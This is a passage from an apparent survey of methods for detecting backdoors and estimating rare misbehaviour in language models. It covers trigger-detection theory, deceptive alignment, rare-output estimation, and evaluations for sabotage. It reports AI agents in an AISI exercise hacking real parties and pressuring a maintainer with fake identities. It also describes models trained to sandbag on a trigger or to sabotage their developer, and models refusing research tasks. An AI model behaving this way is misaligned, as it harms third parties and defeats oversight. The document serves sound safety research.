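If reaching a leaf takes k different questions, 2^−k of all inputs reach it. If the original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 1% chance of reaching any leaf that receives no more than 1 in 100,000 inputs, because 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1%.

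Now suppose the altered tree gives a different answer on the trigger. The two trees must then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If those leaves are at depths j and k, these inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs, and this fraction can't exceed ε. With ε below 10^−10, at least one of the leaves must receive fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs. The trigger is random, so it has at most a 1% chance of reaching a leaf that rare in the original tree. Otherwise, the rare leaf is in the altered tree, at a depth of 17 or more. Raising the alarm when an input reaches that depth in the altered tree therefore gives the right answer at least 99% of the time.

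Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it is based on how the function computes its answer. A similar check is harder to design for other functions. For example, searching a logical formula for gates that receive unusual combinations of values can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple rule on a single input, although every gate in it receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs to the formula.

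### Whether trained networks resemble the constructions

The hardness proofs rely on deliberately designed cryptographic functions. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such functions, and there is some evidence that an attacker who controls only the training labels can't produce them either. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who try to teach a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers.

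If training on labeled examples makes a model follow a trigger rule, then the training procedure is a learning algorithm for that rule. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure to get a working copy of the rule. If no fast algorithm can learn the rule, training can't teach it to the model. For example, the usual training methods could not teach a model a trigger rule that was a noiseless parity on random strings.

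Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the secret turned the rule into a version of a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

As Kaneko explains, the theorem applies only when the defender has examples already correctly labeled as triggers or ordinary inputs, which access to the weights doesn't automatically provide. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random choices made during training. It therefore helps a company that has collected triggers from past incidents much more than one that has never seen a trigger. Searching for unknown triggers in large language models is a separate problem.

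Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly when it detects signs that training is over. In the game, f would be a model that behaves well everywhere, and f* would be the deceptive one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that the voting defence probably wouldn't work against deceptive alignment. The trigger isn't random, because it depends on what the model has learned to recognize. A new model trained to imitate the first might also become deceptive for the same reasons, in which case the votes would all be for the faulty answer.

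ARC also considers it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the proof. But most trained networks are hard for people to understand, so a network could contain a hidden trigger even without cryptography. This worry is reasonable, although a trigger that today's researchers can't find is much weaker evidence of hardness than a proof that no fast algorithm can find it.

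A defender who saw how the model was made might be better able to detect a trigger. In the circuit construction, the attacker uses a secret key, and anyone with that key could easily detect the trigger. A developer who trains a model has the training data and can record every training step. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender receives such a record. Nobody has shown that this record would be enough to detect a trigger in a real network.

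### Defence without learning

Relearning the model may reproduce the fault, so it would be useful to know how far defence can go without learning. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Each function has one special input where somebody may have changed the output. The functions are too random to learn efficiently, but their descriptions list the special input, so the defender only has to check whether a given input matches it.

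This example is contrived, and the functions are fast to compute only if every program has access to a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that cryptographic functions could replace that source. Decision trees are a more natural example, but nobody knows whether they are hard to learn from uniformly random examples. Even if they are, a defender who can choose inputs and see the tree's outputs can learn it efficiently.

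The open problem is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's alignment research agenda, lists this as a central challenge. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a candidate, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these circuits are not efficiently learnable, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

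UK AISI also asks whether the hardness results would still hold if researchers could describe a model as a small circuit that calls on parts they don't fully understand. Most encryption needs large circuits, so a small one might be unable to hide a trigger cryptographically, though the parts it calls could still contain one.

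## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models

A tester who can't rule out a trigger can still ask how often inputs from a stated distribution would set one off. This is a rate property, but random tests are too weak to establish very low rates. After 65,536 tests without a violation, the zero-failure bound supports a rate below about 1 in 22,000. The tester would very probably see no violations in that many tests whether the true rate was one in ten million or one in a trillion.

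Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study whether other methods can tell such rates apart. They call the task *low probability estimation*. The tester has to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the inputs come from a formally specified distribution. Even a tiny probability can matter, because a deployed model may handle far more inputs than it saw in training, and dangerous inputs may be more common in deployment.

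### The benchmark

To choose its next token, a language model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the input alone determined the output. The rare event was that a particular token, such as "tree", had the highest logit.

The models were transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and Python code. Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, each of which draws the 21 to 34 tokens of a prompt independently. One produces random English words and another produces random hexadecimal digits. A third fills in the pattern "A for …, R for …, C for …" with random words that start with the right letter. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and tried them on the other four only after the methods were final. The results were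 similar on both sets.

To closely approximate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use roughly 2^16 (65,536) runs. Even the most likely of the chosen tokens would appear less than once on average in that many random runs.

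### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one. Each sample that produces the token counts as p(x)/q(x), and every other sample counts as 0. The estimate is the average of these numbers.

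For example, a model might output "tree" only when three particular words stand in three particular positions, and each word might independently have a 1% chance of being in its place. The true probability is then 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester raises each word's chance to 50%, so about one sample in eight produces "tree". To correct for the raised chances, the tester gives each success a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. With 8,000 samples, the tester sees about 1,000 successes, and the estimate is 1,000 × 0.000008/8,000, or one in a million. Its typical error is about 3%. Plain random sampling would need more than a billion runs to be as accurate.

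The correction is right on average as long as every input that produces the token can still occur. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the search missed some of these inputs. Suppose a second set of three words, in the same positions and as likely as the first, also produces "tree", so the true probability is two in a million. The new distribution makes these words rarer because the favoured words take up half of the probability. If 1,000 testers each made one estimate, about 999 would never see the second set and would report half the true value. The other one would report a value nearly 500 times too high.

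Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding a good distribution. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* changes the probabilities at each position separately. It runs a batch of 256 inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely and draws the next batch from the new distribution, for 256 batches in total.

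This can fail when two tokens matter only in combination. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* accounts for combinations by taking a random walk through complete prompts. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the new prompt by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on prompts with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

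### Extrapolating from activations

In *activation extrapolation*, the tester runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The tester then fits a probability distribution to the activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. This method doesn't require finding an input that produces the token.

The simplest version measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, then estimates how often this gap would reach zero by assuming it is roughly normally distributed.

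*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* uses the model's last activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all the logits. After rescaling these numbers so that they are uncorrelated, the method finds the smallest change from the average that would give the target token the highest logit. It splits the list recorded from each run into a part along the direction of this change and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder and counts the pairs that produce the token. With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, and a sorting step avoids checking them one by one.

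If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the rare event, the number of runs needed falls to about its square root. An event with probability 10^−8 then takes about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If one part alone determines whether the token appears, recombining the parts doesn't reduce the number of runs. The parts can also be uncorrelated but still depend on each other. If their extreme values tend to occur together, the estimate stays wrong however many runs the tester adds. This seems to happen in practice. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, its accuracy levelled off and stayed worse than that of importance sampling.

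### Which methods did better

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. The average scores were as follows (lower is better):

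| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution for the shortfall | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

At this budget, plain sampling can do little better than a constant guess. Both kinds of importance sampling, which rely on search, beat recombination on all three models, but their estimates are still often far off. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors of the logarithm. On the four-layer model, these correspond to a typical error of a factor of about 14 for the constant guess, 9 for recombination, 7 for importance sampling with separate tokens and 5 for importance sampling with the random walk.

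The random walk did relatively better on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more there. On the "A for …, R for …" prompts, the random walk scored 0.55 on the four-layer model, while the method that treats tokens separately scored 2.30. Recombination can use one set of runs for all 256 tokens, whereas importance sampling needs a new search for each.

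### When the search finds nothing

If importance sampling finds no input that produces the token, its estimate of the token's probability is 0. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that this happens often for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's fitted curve made these zero estimates less visible, but they fitted it using the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have.

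Parulekar and Liu's own method adapts *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores each point by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. Suppose we start with 1,000 random points and set the first level at the score that only the top 100 reach. We replace the other 900 with copies of those 100. Then we move all the points at random many times, rejecting any move that falls below the level, so that they spread out over the region above it.

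One tenth of the points reached the first level. If a tenth of the new points reach the second level, and so on, and the token wins at the sixth, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^−6

No step required an event rarer than one in ten.

Small moves are hard to make in text, so Parulekar and Liu make them in the model's last activations. They use 2,000 points and keep about 40% at each level, so a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 levels. The moves follow a probability distribution fitted to 65,536 recorded activations, and the estimates depend heavily on its shape. In a test with the hexadecimal prompts, a normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of 12 tokens. The distribution they chose, which makes extreme values more likely, did so for only one.

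The method still fits a distribution that treats the rescaled activations as independent, and it may count some points that correspond to no text. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also propose a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. If the true probability is P and the estimate is E, the penalty is

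P^(α−2) ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = P to t = E

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when E is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3.0 for an estimate that is either ten times too low or ten times too high. With α = 2, the formula is Wu and Hilton's apart from ε, and the penalties are 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. For any α, reporting one's honest estimate minimizes the expected penalty.

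On the four-layer model, without any fitted curve, the average penalties were:

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,550 |

Importance sampling came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but is now far behind, mainly because of the penalty for estimating zero. With the values of ε used for these figures, an estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of about 1,070 when α = 1.5 and about 3 million when α = 2. The averages for importance sampling therefore mostly reflect how often it found nothing, rather than how accurate it was when it found something. It also had much less compute than splitting.

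The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beats recombination clearly on the one-layer and four-layer models and barely on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination beats splitting on all three. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it makes few underestimates, which this penalty weights most heavily. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

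A safety tester would usually rather overestimate a danger than underestimate it, which favours recombination. But recombination overestimates because it relies on a false independence assumption, and the same assumption could make it underestimate on another model.

Uncertainty in the reference probabilities also makes the comparison less reliable. A token with probability 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value can easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer beat recombination consistently at α = 1.5, so its advantage is mainly on the rarer tokens. They caution that their method doesn't certify safety. None of the methods tested on this benchmark gives a useful bound on the chance that its estimate is wrong.

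### Training a model to lower the estimate

A developer could use a probability estimate to make a model safer. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, the developer can calculate which small change in the weights lowers the estimate most, make that change, and repeat.

With importance sampling, only inputs that produce the bad output contribute to the estimate. Lowering the estimate therefore requires finding such inputs and training the model to respond differently, which is essentially adversarial training. Wu and Hilton describe training against an estimated probability as a generalization of this method. With activation extrapolation, the developer can lower the estimate even when no search finds a bad input, so training against it might remove failures that adversarial training would miss.

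Wu and Hilton propose this but don't test it. Training may lower the estimate without lowering the probability. If an estimate assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, training could make them tend to be extreme together, which the estimate would miss. The Alignment Research Center's plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it, but nobody has built one for a language model.

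### Why an estimate might not need an example

Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to forge convincing documents from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies. It may be easier to write a distribution over documents that includes a convincing forgery somewhere. The tester doesn't know who will be president in 2032, but can randomize the name along with other details. An estimator that examined the model's internals might then identify three neurons that each check one detail and that trigger the bad behaviour if all three fire at once, without having to find the documents that make them fire.

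Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling fails to estimate the probability of a given hash because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. Treating the hash as random still gives a good estimate of 2^−256.

This reasoning works for rate properties but not for universal ones. For the program that stores the hash of one bad 128-bit string, treating the hash as random gives an estimated violation rate of 2^−256, but the true rate is 2^−128. Both rates are negligible, so the error does not matter for a rate property. But the estimate would be the same for the program that stores random bits, which almost certainly has no bad string, so it cannot be used to determine whether a bad string exists.

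Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples. A tester who knows the structure can instead estimate each event's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^−18.

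ARC conjectures that something similar is possible in general. According to its *matching sampling principle*, every network has a short explanation of its structure that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation may be as long as the network, and people may not be able to understand it, since only the algorithm has to use it. In another version of the conjecture, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation. Such a program could also record that someone had planted a bad string.

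ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", like its defence for decision trees, so they can't assume that the tested inputs are typical. Suppose the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method with no further explanation for those outputs would count only the hundred tested inputs and estimate the average at 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't yet fully precise.

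### Results on untrained networks

In 2025, ARC reported mechanistic algorithms that match sampling on several random problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu of the benchmark), Lecomte and colleagues (2026), reports beating sampling at estimating the average output of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next.

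If the input to a single ReLU neuron follows the standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 1% takes about 21,000 random samples. For a whole network, the algorithm calculates the average of each neuron in a layer, how the neurons vary together and, when it needs more accuracy, how far their joint distribution departs from a normal one. It then uses these figures to calculate the same ones for the next layer, without ever running the network on an input.

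For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling to a typical error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time at most proportional to n/ε², provided that the number of layers is fixed and ε is at most on the order of 1/n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, however, because its code was not optimized for the hardware.

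The gains were larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N random samples. ARC also trained one network to imitate another using only such estimates, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

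### Whether it would work on large models

These methods depend on the weights being random. Training can create intricate dependencies between neurons that the algorithm leaves out, and a trigger would presumably be one of them. ARC hopes an explanation built during training could show which dependencies to track, but says it is a long way from training frontier models this way. Until someone demonstrates this, the results are good evidence that estimation can beat sampling without finding an example of the rare output, but weak evidence that it can do so for a model with a hidden fault.

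The evidence from trained language models is also narrow. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as untested at modern scale, since the benchmark's largest model has four layers. The benchmark's prompts consist of independent random tokens, and its rare events are single tokens, which a developer could block, whereas a dangerous plan may run to thousands of tokens. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the institute's research agenda, still lists low probability estimation as an open problem, on the grounds that a system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail.

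Parulekar and Liu report that in 2026 Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of complete harmful replies to fixed prompts by making a model more likely to produce such replies and then reweighting the results. This is importance sampling, so the method still has to produce examples of the harm.

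## Testing large language models for rare misbehaviour

Testers usually study a large language model by putting it in invented situations and checking what it does. Each run is a draw from a distribution the tester created, so a set of runs without misbehaviour can certify at most a rate property under that distribution. A few hundred runs are enough to find common misbehaviour, but they are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a billion queries.

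### A failure in one run out of twelve

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks 122 times, using AI agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

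Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 4.5% to 14.4%. A small test is enough to find a failure this common, because 36 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in, and the other was among the 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such runs, but they took part in only 44 in total. If each took part in about nine, the absence of such runs rules out only rates above 28% for any one model.

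The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and reused, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. The conditions were unusual too. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

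AISI discovered the behaviour when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the exercise. An earlier test could have found no such behaviour because nobody checked for it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar cases.

### No confirmed sabotage in four models

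*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more reassuring result. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another language model, the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and made up the output of every software tool. In a typical scenario, the user asked the assistant to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself, for instance by writing training data. The research would change the tested model itself in some scenarios and a different model in others.

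An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Human reviewers checked some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

Souly and colleagues don't state how many runs they made, so a reader can't turn this result into a bound on the sabotage rate.

Even if the run count were known, the bound would need some corrections. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do the research, and a model that refuses a task cannot covertly sabotage it. If a model refused half the tasks, 300 runs would contain only 150 opportunities for covert sabotage. The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so several branches can share the same opening. Counting each branch as a separate run would overstate the sample size.

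The grader may also miss sabotage. If it catches a share s of real cases, n clean runs support only the claim that the rate is below 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half the cases doubles the bound. Here s is unknown, because Souly and colleagues had no confirmed example of sabotage to tune the grader on.

The results from April and July don't contradict each other, since they concern different models and different kinds of misbehaviour.

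### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Suppose people send a model 1.2 billion queries a week. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per query then happens 1.2 times a week on average, and the chance of at least one in any week is 70%. To rule out that failure rate with random tests, a tester needs about 3 billion runs without a failure, which is as many queries as the model receives in two and a half weeks. A person or a program also has to check every output.

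Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Language models normally choose their output partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The method uses each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one output shows the behaviour in question. A tester who runs 1,000 queries once each may see no failures, but the elicitation probabilities still show how likely each query was to produce one.

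Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let p_n be the level that only one query in n reaches. A tester with 1,000 queries can estimate p_100 and p_1,000 but needs a forecast for p_1,000,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

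ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Since one query in n reaches p_n, setting the share to 1/n and rearranging gives

−ln p_n = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so k is positive and −ln p_n shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−10, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−7. The size of the exponent has fallen by 30%, from 10 to 7, and the law predicts another 30% fall with each further tenfold drop in frequency. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^−4.9, one in 100,000 about 10^−3.4, and one in a million about 10^−2.4, or 0.4%.

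The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape for elicitation scores, but it remains an assumption.

### How accurate the forecasts were

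The main experiment by Jones and colleagues covered 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to get instructions for making it. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer or a telltale keyword within it. This takes only one pass through the model, because the model computes the probability of each next token. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for larger sets.

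A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, served as the baseline. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
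| Chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are rough, since an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line through the top scores gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

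The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit one. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

A model can give the same harmful information in many different wordings, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete outputs per query and counted how many contained the keyword. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they limited this experiment to 10,000 queries because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query's elicitation probability is one in a million, even 500 samples will usually contain no failures. They suggest importance sampling as a way to measure such probabilities with less compute.

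Jones and colleagues also studied misbehaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often a system prompt would make that option more likely than not. When no system prompt in the test set did so, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while forecasts based on the normal distribution were off by a factor of more than 10,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would actually do.

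### What the forecasts assume

The experiments cover deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues argue that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six factors of ten, twice as far as they tested. In the example above, where the exponent is 7 for one query in 1,000 and shrinks by 30% with each factor of ten, the forecast elicitation probability for one query in a billion is about 15%. If the exponent shrank by 20% instead, the forecast would be 1.5%. Ten data points may not be enough to tell these slopes apart. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts tended to be too high in one application, and that this bias grew as they extrapolated further.

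A more basic assumption is that the rarest queries continue the pattern of the ten worst ones in the test. A trigger can break this pattern. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, and the trigger doesn't affect the model's responses to other queries. A test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the phrase, so its ten highest scores and the resulting forecast will be the same as for a model without the trigger. The method needs fewer queries because it assumes the tail is regular, so it can't also test whether that assumption holds for queries this rare.

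The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Past traffic may be a good guide to ordinary use, but attackers change their queries when they see what works.

### Searching for a bad context

A tester can search for an input that causes a rare failure instead of waiting for the failure to appear in a sample. Suppose a model behaves well on one prompt but would misbehave on some related prompt, called a *bad context*. Given the first prompt, the tester must find the bad context. As with other violations, anyone can confirm a proposed bad context by running the model on it, but finding one is much harder.

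Testing for rare misbehaviour needs a careful definition, because with enough effort people can find strange prompts that make most current models produce bad outputs. The property "no prompt leads to a harmful answer" is therefore usually false, even for a model with no tendency to misbehave by itself. Testers care more about prompts that could plausibly come up in use, so one partial solution is to require that the prompt reads like natural language.

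*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for such searches. In 205 of them, the goal is to find fluent text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a model, such as one that responds to mentions of celebrities. In another 500, the goal is to change one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The remaining ten use models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present, and the goal is to recover the trigger, given a description of the misbehaviour.

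The main search methods were white-box, using the tested model's gradients to choose which token to change next, with a penalty for unnatural text. Some versions also had another language model occasionally rewrite the candidates. The comparison method prompted GPT-4o to write suitable text without access to the tested model's internals.

Access to the model's internals helped a lot with the feature tasks. For 97% of the features, the basic gradient method found text that activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's text did. GPT-4o did better on the stories because it worked from a known target word and wrote more fluently. The gradient method sometimes found unintended solutions. In a story about a healthcare plan that experts might call "rash", it inserted "shingles", which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely.

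The searches mostly failed to find the triggers. Three of the models deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The better method recovered the one-token trigger in 5.1% of cases and never recovered the longer ones. It also failed completely on a model that gave wrong answers when a system log indicated an audit. It partly succeeded on a model triggered by news from after the model's training period, producing phrases about recent events. Graham and colleagues scored only about 50 outputs per method, so the percentages are imprecise.

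They attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase appears. If "blooming" has no effect without "flower", the gradient does not favour keeping "blooming". The black-box tester had the same difficulty finding the program's one bad 128-bit string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion two-token phrases and 10^15 three-token phrases. At 1,000 runs per second, trying them all would take about four months for two tokens and over 30,000 years for three.

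Graham and colleagues then gave the search more help on the audit task. They used examples with and without the trigger to train a *probe*, a simple formula that detects the trigger from the model's internal activations. When they set the search to raise the probe's output instead of the probability of a wrong answer, its prompts caused the misbehaviour in nearly 100% of cases. The search method can therefore work when it has a good target, but a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have the examples needed to train the probe.

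### What a failed search shows

Bertolino and Strigini's formula for software tests that find no failures also applies to a failed search, where t is the probability that the search would have found a bad context if one existed. If t is 5.1%, as for the one-token password, a single failed search lowers the probability that the model has a trigger from 50% to only 48.7%. If t were 95%, that probability would fall below 5%.

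Repeating the search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. At 5.1% per attempt, 58 failed attempts are as informative as one failed search with t = 95%. For the longer passwords, all attempts failed, and nobody knows whether t is 3% or one in a billion. If somebody altered a model using the undetectable methods that cryptographers have constructed, t would be close to zero for any fast search, even one that could read the weights.

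Testers can estimate t by planting behaviours in models and counting how many the search finds. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used this approach to check *Bloom*, an automated testing tool. A tester gives Bloom a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging someone's delusions. A language model invents scenarios that might bring it out, then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the tested model. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

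The researchers induced ten unusual behaviours, including flattery and defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, by adding instructions to a model's system prompt. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the original for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. Bloom's judge also agreed fairly well with people, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between its scores and human scores on 40 conversations.

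The results depended heavily on which model ran the conversations. When the planted tendency was to become more and more cheerful, most models produced a gap of about six points between the altered and original versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point. A tester therefore needs to measure t again after changing the search.

Bloom's released results cover four behaviours in 16 models, with 300 conversations for each combination. If none of the 300 scored 7 or more, the zero-failure bound would put the elicitation rate below 1% in scenarios of this kind. Making this claim for all 64 combinations at once, with 95% confidence overall, would raise the limit to 2.4%. These limits are useful for comparing models but millions of times too high to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure. The scenarios are also designed to bring out the behaviour, so the elicitation rate doesn't estimate how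 often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller audit, in which a person worked with an automated auditing agent. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, the company that ran the study. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Catching all three is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still do so about one time in twenty.

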